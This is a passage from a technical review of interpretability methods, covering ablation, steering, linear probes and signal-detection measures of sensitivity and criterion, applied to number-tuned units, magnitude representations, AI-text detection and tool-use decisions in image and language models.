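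This kind of redundancy could explain why *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that removing one sparse-autoencoder feature rarely changed the behaviour associated with it, so it steered features in both directions instead. But steering shows what happens when a feature changes, not how much the network would lose without it.

Sampling the answers can make A look much more important. Sampling at temperature T is equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of about 1.8T to the logit difference and then choosing the answer with the higher score. Ablating A does not reduce this noise. Suppose L is the average of A and B, and T is 1. Before ablation, the signal is 1 and the total noise is √(0.75 + 3.29), or 2.01. Afterwards, the signal is 0.5 and the noise is √(0.25 + 3.29), or 1.88. Ablation therefore lowers d′ by 47%, compared with 13% without sampling.

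The size of this effect depends on how strongly the features influence the logits. If L is ten times the average, the sampling noise is relatively small and the loss is 17%. If sampling noise dominates, the loss approaches 50%, A's share of the signal. A software setting unrelated to the network's features can therefore change how much the network seems to depend on A. Sampling at T = 1 with L equal to the average also lowers A's choice probability from 0.92 to about 0.67. The experimenter should report results for L or the higher-scoring answer first, and any results for sampled answers separately.

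### The closest published studies

Searches of preprints up to October 2026 found no study that ran the whole procedure on one model feature. The nearest match is *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026), which tests how language models compare numbers. Cacioli measured accuracy at different number ratios, calculated d′ from the models' choices, and steered along a direction for numerical size at four strengths, with ten random directions for comparison. The study doesn't report a neurometric function or a choice correlation for the numerical-size direction.

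The direction came from a linear probe trained on only 26 numbers, in a layer with 4,096 dimensions. With so many dimensions, the probe fitted the numbers perfectly at every layer, so the fit could not be used to choose which layer to test. Cacioli acknowledges this and used other checks, including whether the main pattern of variation between the numbers followed their size. A neurometric function for numbers not used to train the probe would test more directly how much information the direction carries.

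Other studies cover different parts of the procedure. Kumaran and colleagues measured psychometric functions and analysed the logit difference within evidence levels, but left the internal representations behind it for future work. Dong and colleagues combined a rule-based evidence scale with random controls and steering along a direction chosen to move the criterion. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) steers one learned feature and measures the change in correct tool use. This addresses the intervention claim but does not compare the feature's threshold with the model's.

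## What recordings from artificial networks show

Number is useful for comparing units with behaviour because the experimenter can set the evidence level exactly by choosing how many items to show. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, reported units tuned to number in a network trained only to recognise objects in photographs. Each unit responds most to a preferred number and progressively less to numbers further from it. Neurons in the monkey's prefrontal cortex respond in much the same way.

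### Selecting the number units

In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) describe how Nasr and colleagues selected these units, and dispute the result. The network processed 336 images, seven for each combination of 16 numbers (from 1 to 30) and three styles. In one style, the dots had random sizes and spacing. In another, their total area and density were the same for every number. In the third, the items had different shapes but always covered the same overall extent.

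An analysis of variance then tested each of the 37,632 units in the final convolutional layer. A unit counted as number-selective if its response depended significantly on number (p < 0.01) but not on the style or on the combination of style and number. By this definition, 3,601 units (9.6%) were selective.

When Zhang and Wu repeated the analysis with 20 images per combination, about 2% of the units passed, and with 80 images none did. They also ran the original small test on an untrained network with random weights, and 12.8% of its units passed. They concluded that the number-selective units resulted from using too few images.

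If no unit responded to number and the test's assumptions held, about 1% of the units, or roughly 370, would pass by chance. Chance alone therefore does not explain the 3,601 that passed. Using more images should make a real effect of number easier to detect, but it also makes it easier to detect an effect of style, which disqualifies the unit.

Suppose a unit's average response differs by 0.2 standard deviations between two of the styles. With seven images per combination, each style has 112 images, so the difference is only 1.5 times its standard error and the unit passes. With 80 images per combination, the difference is 5.1 times its standard error and the unit fails. The selected units probably responded to number as well as to other features.

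Zhang and Wu then trained a network of the same design to name the number of items. It was right 95.6% of the time on new images of the same kind, and 68.4% of its final-layer units were number-selective. About 60% still met the definition with 100 images per combination. When the items varied 50% more in size than in training, none of the units met it with 100 images, but the network still named the right number 64.2% of the time, well above the 6% or so expected from guessing.

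### Selective units in untrained networks

Zhang and Wu regarded the selective units in their untrained network as proof that the method was flawed. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) found similar units after randomly shuffling the weights of a trained network, but concluded in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* that number tuning can arise without learning.

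*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes a simple way a unit could come to respond most to an intermediate number, by taking a weighted sum of units whose activity rises with number and units whose activity falls. If one unit's responses to five increasing numbers are 0, 2, 3, 3 and 3, and another's are 3, 3, 3, 2 and 0, their sum is 3, 5, 6, 5 and 3. A unit that adds them responds most to the middle number, and random weights will produce some sums of this kind.

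More recently, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) accepted that such units exist without training and examined what training adds. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, they compared untrained and trained versions of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. They did not cite Zhang and Wu's objection.

| | Untrained | Trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Number-selective units | 7.7% | 5.7% |
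| Correct when comparing numbers of dots | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| Correct when comparing proportions that conflict with counts | 49.9% | 60.6% |

The last row covers the task of choosing which of two images has the higher proportion of white dots. Three white dots out of four is a higher proportion than five out of ten, but a smaller count. When proportion and count conflicted in this way, the untrained network was at chance, although it had more number-selective units. The share of selective units is therefore a poor guide to which judgements a network's activity can support.

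Cho and colleagues explain the improvement by the angle between two directions in a layer's activity, the one along which activity varies with number and the one along which it varies with proportion. Training widened this angle in all 12 network designs they tested. They then changed the angle artificially in the trained networks. Widening it hardly affected how accurately a classifier could decode either quantity, but removing one quantity then did less damage to the other.

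If the directions for two quantities meet at an angle θ, ablating one quantity by removing all variation along its direction also removes a share cos²θ of the variation along the other. At 60 degrees, that share is a quarter. Ablating number could therefore impair judgements of proportion even if the network never uses number to make them.

All the percent-correct figures in the table come from a linear classifier that the experimenters trained on a whole layer. A network trained to recognise objects has no output for number, so it has no psychometric function of its own to compare with a unit's neurometric function. Number-selective units resemble neurons in their tuning, but this resemblance does not test the claim about sensitivity.

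### Networks that judge number themselves

Kajić and Nematzadeh (2023), in *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks*, obtained psychometric functions from image networks. They trained four kinds of network to answer "few" for one or two circles and "many" for six or seven, then tested them on three, four and five as well. Several curves rose smoothly from "few" to "many", like those of animals and people in the same task. Four of the 24 curves were abnormally flat.

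Some curves turned upside down when the test images differed from the training images. In one training set, the total circumference of the circles was constant, so each of n circles had a radius proportional to 1/n. Their total area was also proportional to 1/n, so images with more circles contained less white. Kajić and Nematzadeh suspect that the networks learned to answer "many" when an image contained little white. In images where each circle has a fixed size, more circles mean more white, and the same rule reverses the order of the numbers.

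The curves describe the behaviour of whole networks, which is missing from the work on number-selective units. They also show the risk of measuring a feature on only one kind of image. A feature that tracks total white area could have a neurometric function that closely matches the network's curve on those images, and could even influence the network's answers, without representing number.

### Number neurons in language models

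Language models can answer questions about number, and Wu and colleagues found individual units (which they call "neurons") tuned to number in all 17 models they examined. The response of each model's best unit correlated with number at between 0.68 and 0.98 on data not used to select that unit.

The method used to find such units affects whether they appear to prefer one number or to respond more to larger ones. Wu and colleagues first ranked units by their linear correlation with number and found only units whose responses steadily rose or fell. A unit with responses of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 to the numbers 1 to 5 has a correlation of zero, however reliable it is, so it could never rank highly. When Wu and colleagues fitted a curve that allowed for a peak, they found units with preferred numbers in every model.

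Many of the peaked units in three of the model families kept similar tuning when the number appeared as a word instead of digits. The correlation between the two tuning curves was 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random units. This suggests that the tuning depends on the quantity as well as the written form.

The shape also determines which judgements a unit could support. A unit that prefers 17 may respond equally to 12 and 22, so its response can't indicate which is larger. A response that rises steadily with number does indicate this, so units with such responses are the natural candidates for the sensitivity claim in number comparisons. But Wu and colleagues report correlations with the number itself, which don't show how a unit's threshold compares with the model's.

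### Logarithmic distances and number comparison

In a single-author preprint with hypotheses registered in advance, Cacioli measured both a language model's representation of magnitude and its judgements. The study starts from Weber's law, under which the smallest noticeable difference between two magnitudes is proportional to their size. A logarithmic scale with equal noise everywhere produces this law, because the step from 10 to 20 is as long on that scale as the step from 100 to 200.

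To find out whether language models use such a scale, Cacioli recorded the activations of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, averaged over five sentences. This gave 325 distances between pairs of numbers in each layer. Cacioli tested whether these distances grew with the difference between the numbers or between their logarithms, and repeated the analysis for 19 durations, from a second to a year, and 14 lengths, from a metre to 1,000 kilometres.

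The logarithm described the distances better in all 96 combinations of two models, three kinds of magnitude and 16 layers. These tests are far from independent, since each layer of a transformer adds to the activity it receives from the layer below. For durations, a power law sometimes fitted better than a logarithm. Cacioli acknowledges that any smooth scale that compresses large values would produce similar results.

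For the behavioural test, the models compared quantities written in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Cacioli later added a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B. The threshold ratio in the table is the relative difference a model needs to tell two numbers apart. In humans it is between 0.10 and 0.25.

| | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 74.8% | 83.9% |
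| Threshold ratio | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Better predictor of accuracy | Ratio | Absolute difference | Ratio |

The uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for Llama's threshold ratio runs from 0.04 to 0.36, and Qwen's from 0.04 to 1.53.

The slope also casts doubt on the resemblance to human judgement. An observer with a noisy logarithmic scale who is right 75% of the time when the larger number is 1.2 times the smaller should be right about 57% of the time at a ratio of 1.05 and practically always at a ratio of 3. Llama was right 75.2% of the time at 1.05 and 89.2% at 3, so its curve is much shallower than this observer's. It may convert some of the expressions exactly, which would keep its accuracy high at small ratios, and misread others, which would cause errors at any ratio.

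Mistral scored only 50.0% when comparing numbers written in digits, because it favoured one answer position. Cacioli concludes that Mistral's representation of magnitude is not properly connected to its answers. But on the digit questions in a later experiment, Llama scored 97.6% and Mistral 99.4%, so Mistral's earlier failure seems to depend on the prompt.

Both models were at chance on durations and lengths, even though the distances between their representations were logarithmic. Many of these questions mixed units, as in comparing one year with 200 days, and the models did not represent "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" as similar. They may therefore have failed at converting units rather than at comparing magnitudes. Cacioli had planned to repeat the test with only seconds and only metres if this happened, but did not run it. A logarithmic representation is evidently not enough for comparisons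 across units, but the results do not show whether it would be enough within a single unit.

### A perfect probe and a weak intervention

Cacioli next steered the models along the magnitude direction mentioned earlier to test whether they use the representation. The linear probe that defines this direction predicts the logarithm of a number as a weighted sum of 4,096 activations plus a constant. Fitting the 26 numbers perfectly means solving 26 equations with 4,097 unknowns. Unless the activation patterns are redundant, there are infinitely many solutions, just as infinitely many planes pass through two points in space.

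The fit would also be perfect if someone shuffled the numbers, so that the activations for 7 had to give the logarithm of 300. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that a layer represents magnitude. It also does not identify one direction, because many directions fit the 26 numbers equally well.

The planned experiment used 200 comparison prompts with digits, and the models' near-perfect accuracy left little room for an effect. An additional, exploratory experiment used the mixed-format questions:

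| | Llama, layer 5 | Llama, layer 23 | Mistral, layer 13 | Mistral, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in answer probability | 0.028 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| Effect relative to random directions | 4.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 2.3 |

The preprint's text gives a change of 0.011 instead of 0.001 for Llama's layer 23, but the same ratio to random directions. The intervention had little effect in the later layers, where the distances followed the logarithm most closely. Cacioli infers that the models compare numbers using the early representation, and that the late one serves some other purpose.

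The contrast in specificity is clear only in Llama. The weak late effects also have another possible explanation if the changes were made at the number's position in the text. Information about the number may have reached the positions where the answer forms before layer 23, so changing the number's representation at that layer would be too late to have much effect on the answer. The late representation would then be left over from one the model had already used.

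The experiment tests one direction across a whole layer, so it comes closer to a single feature than the work on distances does. However, the direction was chosen arbitrarily from those that fit perfectly, which weakens the connection. A feature defined independently of the 26 numbers, for example by a sparse autoencoder, would avoid that problem.

### Answers that order texts the wrong way round

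Cacioli also examined a base version of Llama, which had been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Its distances were just as logarithmic, but it scored 50% on the comparison task. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied how that later training, called post-training, affects what models represent and how they answer. He compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions.

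The models judged whether a German text came from a person or an AI. There were 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock scored each text by the log probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human", which is the logit difference for this question. He then converted the area A under the ROC curve for these scores to

d′ = √2 · z(A),

the inverse of the formula used earlier for a neuron and its antineuron. He also trained linear probes on the models' activations and tested them on texts from sources they had not seen.

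| Texts | Probes (median d′) | Base models' answers (range of d′) | Post-trained models' answers (range of d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The probes separated the texts well, but most of the answers were near or below chance. On identical prompts, post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons. The mean change across the six model families was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.56 to −0.11. The mean change was similar (−0.29) when Laubrock averaged over three wordings of the prompt, but only eight of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with every wording, so d′ tends to fall after post-training but does not do so reliably in every model.

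After post-training, Qwen3 had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, which means that an AI text scored higher than a human one in only 24% of pairs. A biased criterion cannot cause this, because adding a constant to every score does not change their order. The scores themselves must rank the texts the wrong way round. Suppose a model answers "AI" when a score is above zero, and two AI texts score −4 and −3 while two human texts score −2 and −1. The model answers "human" every time and is right on half of the texts. Adding 2.5 to every score changes them to −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which makes all four answers wrong, but the human texts still score higher than the AI texts.

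Chance can produce small negative values of d′. For the chat messages, the standard error of d′ near zero would be about 0.15 if the texts were independent, but it is somewhat larger because many share a source. OLMo 3's −0.05 is within that error, while Gemma 3 12B's −0.81 is well beyond it.

Laubrock also shifted the criterion by stating in the prompt that 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where the models did not give nearly every text the same answer, while sensitivity changed reliably in only three of them. Criterion and sensitivity are therefore approximately separable in these models, as signal detection theory assumes.

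The inverted order probably arose in the same way as the inverted curves for number. On the chat messages, most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing, although these were more typical of the human messages. Probes had the same problem. When Laubrock trained a probe on the newspaper segments and applied it to the chat messages, Gemma 3's median d′ was −0.46.

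### What a probe decodes and what a model uses

Geometry explains how a layer can contain good evidence while the answer has negative sensitivity. Suppose each kind of text produces a cloud of activation patterns that spreads equally in every direction. The best probe direction runs from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other. If the answer depends on a direction at an angle θ to it, then

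d′(answer) = d′(probe) · cos θ.

The answer has no sensitivity at 90 degrees and negative sensitivity beyond that. Given the median probe's d′ of 2.66 for newspaper segments, Qwen3's −1.01 corresponds to about 112 degrees. A random direction in a layer with 4,096 dimensions would typically lie within about a degree of 90, giving a d′ of roughly ±0.04, so a model whose answers did not depend on authorship should be close to chance. However, real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so larger values can arise by accident.

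A probe's high d′ is also weak evidence that the model has computed who wrote a text. On the chat messages, a classifier that used only word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73, higher than the median probe's. A probe reached 1.48 using only the average of the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before the first layer. Similarly, Cho and colleagues' classifier compared numbers of dots almost as well with an untrained network as with a trained one. In both cases, much of the decoded information was already in the input.

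To find out where post-training changes the answers, Laubrock exchanged activations between a base model and the version produced by the first stage of post-training. For the textbook summaries, the base version of the Apertus model had a d′ of 0.43, and the later version had a d′ of −0.04. Laubrock then replaced activations halfway through the later version with those from the base model. Replacing the activations for the text left d′ near chance, at −0.11, while replacing those for the words after the text, which contain the question, raised it to 0.41. The two versions therefore differed mainly in how they drew on the text when processing the question.

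The reverse exchange gave a less clear result. With the later version's activations after the text, the base model fell to −0.42, well below either original, so mixing two networks can itself produce effects. Laubrock also warns that information from the text may already have reached the later words by the middle of the network, so the text's representation could matter even if replacing it there has no effect. Replacing it in the lower layers of Apertus did change the answers.

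Post-training can also improve answers. When the models judged whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, probes had perfect or near-perfect accuracy in every model. Several base models failed to use this information in their answers, but they did use it after post-training. These statements are public, whereas Laubrock cannot share the texts from the authorship test.

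These results do not isolate a single feature, because each probe combines activity from a whole layer and the exchanges replace all the activity at the chosen positions. The texts also have no controlled evidence level, so Laubrock's d′ values give one number per collection, not a psychometric function. The results do show that matching a feature to the truth is not enough to explain a model's behaviour, since a feature could separate human from AI texts almost perfectly while the model's answers put them in the opposite order.

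Laubrock also tested whether training could set the direction in which a model uses its information. He trained the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 authorship judgements of news articles. When the judgements were correctly labelled, they improved the model's answers on the newspaper segments and textbook summaries but inverted them on the chat messages. Results from probes on the activations for the texts changed little.

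## What changing units and features does to a model's sensitivity

A probe can easily read information that doesn't affect a model's answers, so experimenters also have to change the network's activity and see how its answers change. Much of the debate about such experiments began with work on image-recognition networks, where removing a clearly tuned unit often did little harm to performance.

### Removing selective units

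Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether networks depend most on their most selective units. They used a small network that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and a 50-layer network trained on the larger ImageNet collection. For each unit they calculated

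selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class it responds to most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A selectivity of 0 means the average is the same for every class, and 1 means the unit responds to only one class. They then set the unit to zero for every image and measured how much the network's error grew. In the two larger networks, they treated all the outputs of one filter, across the whole image, as one unit.

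In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, mainly because of the early layers, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying a network through its most selective units may be misleading.

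Selectivity differs from sensitivity because it compares averages and ignores variability. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for one in every 100 pictures of beds and 0 for all other pictures. Its selectivity is 1, but its d′ between beds and other objects is only about 0.14. Another unit averages 10 for beds and 9 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Its selectivity is 0.05 and its d′ is 10. Morcos and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with mutual information, which measures how much information a unit's activity carries about the class, and got similar results.

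They also found that fixing units at their average did more damage than fixing them at zero, an exception to the earlier advice to use the average. Activations in these networks cannot go below zero and may be zero for many images, so zero may be the more typical value. A third option is to replace a unit's activation with its value for a different input. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this reduced accuracy more than using either zero or the average. The replacement adds evidence for a wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one, so the drop in accuracy overstates the effect of removal alone.

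### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argued that overall accuracy hides the damage done by removing a single unit. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the overall average by 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one class.

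Choosing the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, but not enough to explain losses this large. If removing a unit changed whether the network was right on a random 2% of images, with as many gains as losses, a typical class of 200 test images would change by about 1 point and the worst would lose about 3. Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions from the layer, again choosing the worst class for each. Removing these directions did less damage to individual classes than removing units did.

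Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original experiment, replied that the correlation between a unit's selectivity and its largest effect on any class had a magnitude of only about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant. Selectivity was more useful for predicting which class would be harmed most. Zhou and colleagues made this prediction from each unit's selectivity for all the classes, and were right for 38% of units in networks they had not used to build the predictor, compared with about 0.3% for random guesses.

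Overall accuracy can also hide a feature's role in graded behaviour, for example if the feature matters only at intermediate evidence levels.

Ablation also doesn't show whether a network had to develop selective units, as *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the networks did not need to learn selectivity, and learning it sometimes impaired them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), however, reports that selectivity matters early in training, so its importance in the finished network may not reflect its role in learning.

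### When other units can take over

Redundancy could explain why removing one unit often changes little. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six units that together support the choice of "an" before a vowel. It measures the effect of ablation by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's next-word predictions do not change. Removing any one of the six, even the one with the strongest effect on its own, left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. In another group, which copies from earlier text, removing a single unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A unit's effect on its own therefore does not predict how much removing it will change the model's predictions.

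The effect of removing one unit can be too small to measure. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), the median effect was about a quarter of the change that rounding errors could produce. In all 50 groups of 100 units tested, the individual effects added up to an improvement in the model's predictions, yet removing all 100 units together usually made the predictions worse. The preprint attributes this to units cancelling each other's effects. But a small systematic error in every single-unit measurement could also add up to an apparent improvement in every group, so the evidence for cancellation is weaker than the evidence that the individual effects are too small to measure.

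Removing a direction can reveal an effect that removing a single unit does not. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that removing a unit that distinguished grammatical words from content words barely affected the model's predictions. Removing the direction for that distinction from the whole layer harmed predictions 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal size. The information was spread over many units, and removing the direction took it from all of them.

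An ablation can also weaken an answer without reversing it. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. In one vision-language model, removing 21 heads together changed many answers, but in 85.5% of those cases, removing any one of them alone did not. Removing one head still lowered the answer's lead in logits by 0.2 to 1.7. Counting only reversed answers would miss these contributions, which is another reason to measure the logit difference.

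Redundancy may also depend on the strength of the evidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that different groups of units can more often support the same answer when a model is unsure. If this holds for graded tasks, removing one unit could affect the model's answers least when the evidence is weak, which is where the psychometric function is steepest and the test should be most sensitive.

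The remedy is to remove candidates together as well as separately, as in the example of features A and B. But removing a large group of units can do damage almost regardless of which ones they are, so a joint ablation needs random groups of the same size for comparison. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), ablating the 0.5% of units most involved in grammar reduced performance by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. Ablating the top 5% reduced it by 15.17%, compared with 12.72% for random units.

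### Steering that moves the criterion

Steering can change a model's answers without changing how well it tells the cases apart. Dong and colleagues examined this with their tool-use questions, in which the evidence ΔU is how much closer a tool would bring a room, for instance, to its goal. They fitted 44 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, with

P(Yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a is the slope and τ is the criterion. Larger models in the same family usually had steeper slopes. For the Qwen3 models, a rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion.

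The rate of "yes" answers jumped between ΔU = −1 and ΔU = 0 and was flat on either side. The jump was significant in 19 of the 21 models whose criterion Dong and colleagues could estimate well with reasoning turned off. No model reliably answered "yes" more often at ΔU = 3 than at ΔU = 1, although the formula, with a slope of 0.58 and a criterion of zero, predicts a rise from 64% to 85%. A simple step predicted new answers as well as the logistic curve did. The fitted slope therefore mostly reflects the height of one step, not a gradual increase.

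The questions may explain some of this flatness. They describe the state's severity only with words such as "slightly" or "dangerously", and the model has to judge the tool's strength. When a model from another family rated the tools on the same three-point scale of strength, its ratings exactly matched the assigned ones in only two-thirds of cases. If the models judge a tool's strength differently from its assigned rating, their answers will follow the size of ΔU less closely.

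To steer a model, Dong and colleagues trained a probe to predict the model's own yes-or-no answers from its activations. They then added the probe's direction to the activations during When2Call, a separate test of when to call a tool. In Mistral-24B, the share of calls rose from 37% to 55% and the criterion c fell from +0.39 to −0.13. In Mistral-24B and two of the other four models they focused on, the shift was at least three times as large as with random directions of the same length.

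The evidence that steering left sensitivity unchanged is weaker. Half of the When2Call examples required a call, so for a fixed d′, accuracy is highest when the criterion c is zero. Moving c from +0.39 to −0.13 should therefore have made Mistral-24B more accurate, but its accuracy fell by 3.2 points. If accuracy means the share of correct decisions to call or not, d′ must have fallen too. If d′ had started at 1, it would have ended at about 0.76. Dong and colleagues' method permitted a loss of this size, because they chose the steering strength that lowered c most while keeping d′ within 25% of its original value.

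They have better evidence from models trained to imitate steered copies of themselves. The training moved the criterion of all four models. None had a significant change in slope, although Mistral-24B's fell from 0.59 to 0.42. The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on the criterion, stayed within 0.02 of its original value on five other tests.

Much of the criterion shift in these trained models was a preference for the word "yes". On the tool-use questions, most of the shift changed sign when Dong and colleagues reversed the wording so that "no" meant using the tool. In a related steering experiment, adding a constant to one answer's score, regardless of the evidence, worked as well as steering in 19 of 20 comparisons. But word preference doesn't explain the whole shift, because on two tests without yes-or-no answers, the trained models shifted further than models trained only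 to favour "yes".

### Why a shift is not a graded signal

Steering reveals how strongly a direction affects the answer, but not whether activity along it normally follows the evidence. Suppose the logit difference L rises by 0.6 with each step of evidence, and an experimenter compares two features:

| | Feature that tracks the evidence | Feature that favours "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal rise in activation per step of evidence | 0.4 | 0 |
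| Change in L per unit of activation | 1 | 1 |
| Shift after adding 0.4 to the feature, in steps of evidence | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Slope of L after fixing the feature at its average | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Steering either feature produces the same shift. Only ablation distinguishes them, because removing the first reduces the slope by two thirds and removing the second leaves it unchanged. Dong and colleagues measured how steering moved the criterion, but not how much removing the direction reduced the slope. Their direction also combined activity from a whole layer rather than isolating a single feature. Because it was fitted to the model's answers, it would have picked up a preference for "yes" even if it carried no graded evidence.

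Plotting a model's answers against steering strength does not show whether steering changed its sensitivity or only its bias towards one answer. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that in a simplified model, steering shifts each logit in proportion to the steering strength. The probability of one of two answers then follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, even if the feature only favours "yes". *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found such curves when steering models towards particular personas. It interprets steering as a change in the model's prior belief. Such a change corresponds to a change of criterion in signal detection theory, because it moves the log-odds by a constant without altering the effect of new evidence.

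Steering can appear to change sensitivity when the test is small. In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a vision-language model judged which of 65 buildings were unsafe. Steering it towards fear moved the criterion c from 1.354 to −0.161 and lowered sensitivity, d′, from 1.521 to 1.028. The unsteered values come from 10 hits among 37 unsafe buildings and no false alarms among the other 28, with the usual correction to keep z finite. A single false alarm would have lowered the unsteered d′ to 1.03, about the same as the steered value, so the data are too few to show that steering made the model less sensitive.

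### Several doses and several features

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) tested features at several strengths, alone and together, and compared them with random directions. The table shows how often the output of one model, Qwen3-1.7B, contained certain kinds of language. The AI-disclaimer feature usually responds to phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts", and the other feature responds to text about people making art.

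| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer feature: outputs with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Art feature: outputs with philosophical words | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |

Strengthening the disclaimer feature made disclaimers rarer, and at +500 the model often replaced them with contemplative language about introspection. Disclaimers also became rarer at −1000, so an experimenter who tested only one direction would conclude either that the feature produces disclaimers (from −1000) or that it suppresses them (from +1000). These changes are also very large compared with the average length of the layer's activation vector, which is about 1,577.

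Even when the curve always rises, testing two features at one dose is not enough to compare them. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* borrows the distinction between potency, the dose needed for half of the maximum effect, and efficacy, the maximum effect. Suppose one feature can change the answer by at most 0.5 and reaches half of that at a dose of 1, while another can change it by at most 1 and reaches half of that at a dose of 3. If both curves have the form maximum × dose/(dose + half-effect dose), each feature changes the answer by 0.25 at a dose of 1. At a dose of 9, the first changes it by 0.45 and the second by 0.75.

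Large doses can also damage the text in ways that common checks miss. With the disclaimer feature at +500, the outputs passed a check for very short outputs and repeated words, but only 12 of 96 had varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The text's probability under the unsteered model is not a reliable check either, because repetitive phrases are easy to predict. In a two-choice task, the experimenter can also check whether the two permitted answers still receive nearly all of the probability.

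Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then suppressed three features of the same model together, those for disclaimers, philosophy of mind and wonder. Subtracting 500 along any one of them left unrelated tasks, such as writing a soup recipe, intact. When they subtracted 500 along all three, some outputs kept the form of an answer but filled it with meaningless codes:

| Condition | Outputs with placeholder codes |
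|---|---|
| All three features at −500 | 7 of 72 |
| Philosophy feature alone at −1000 | 1 of 90 |
| Five other sets of three features at −500 | 0 of 360 |
| Fifty random directions at −1000 | 6 of 2,400 |

The other sets and the random directions changed the activations by about as much, so the size of the change cannot explain the codes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features can replace one another individually but are jointly necessary for coherent content.

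That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Suppressing three features at −500 is nearly as large a change as suppressing one at −1000, and the uncertainty intervals for those two conditions overlap slightly. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing one feature did about as much damage as suppressing three when the changes were similar in size. Subtracting 500 can also push a feature far below zero instead of just removing it. The sparse autoencoder never assigns a feature a negative value, so the codes may come from abnormal activity rather than missing information. A test of whether the three features are jointly necessary would set them all to zero or to their averages.

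### When ablation and steering agree

Single features are still worth testing, because redundancy varies a great deal between networks and tasks. One unit was critical for copying text, and *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* attributes 60.3% of one group's effect to a single attention head in the model PaliGemma 3B. The best evidence for a feature's role in graded behaviour would come from ablation and steering experiments that agree on the size of its contribution.

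Suppose each step of evidence raises the logit difference L by a and the feature's activation by s, and each unit of activation adds g to L. Ablating the feature by fixing it at its average lowers the slope of L by gs, a fraction gs/a of the original. Steering the feature by adding s to its activation shifts the curve by gs/a steps of evidence. The fraction of the slope removed should therefore equal the shift in steps, as it does for the evidence-tracking feature above, where both are 0.67. If ablation removes much less of the slope than steering predicts, later layers may be compensating. This comparison should use the slope of the average logit difference, because ablation can also remove noise.

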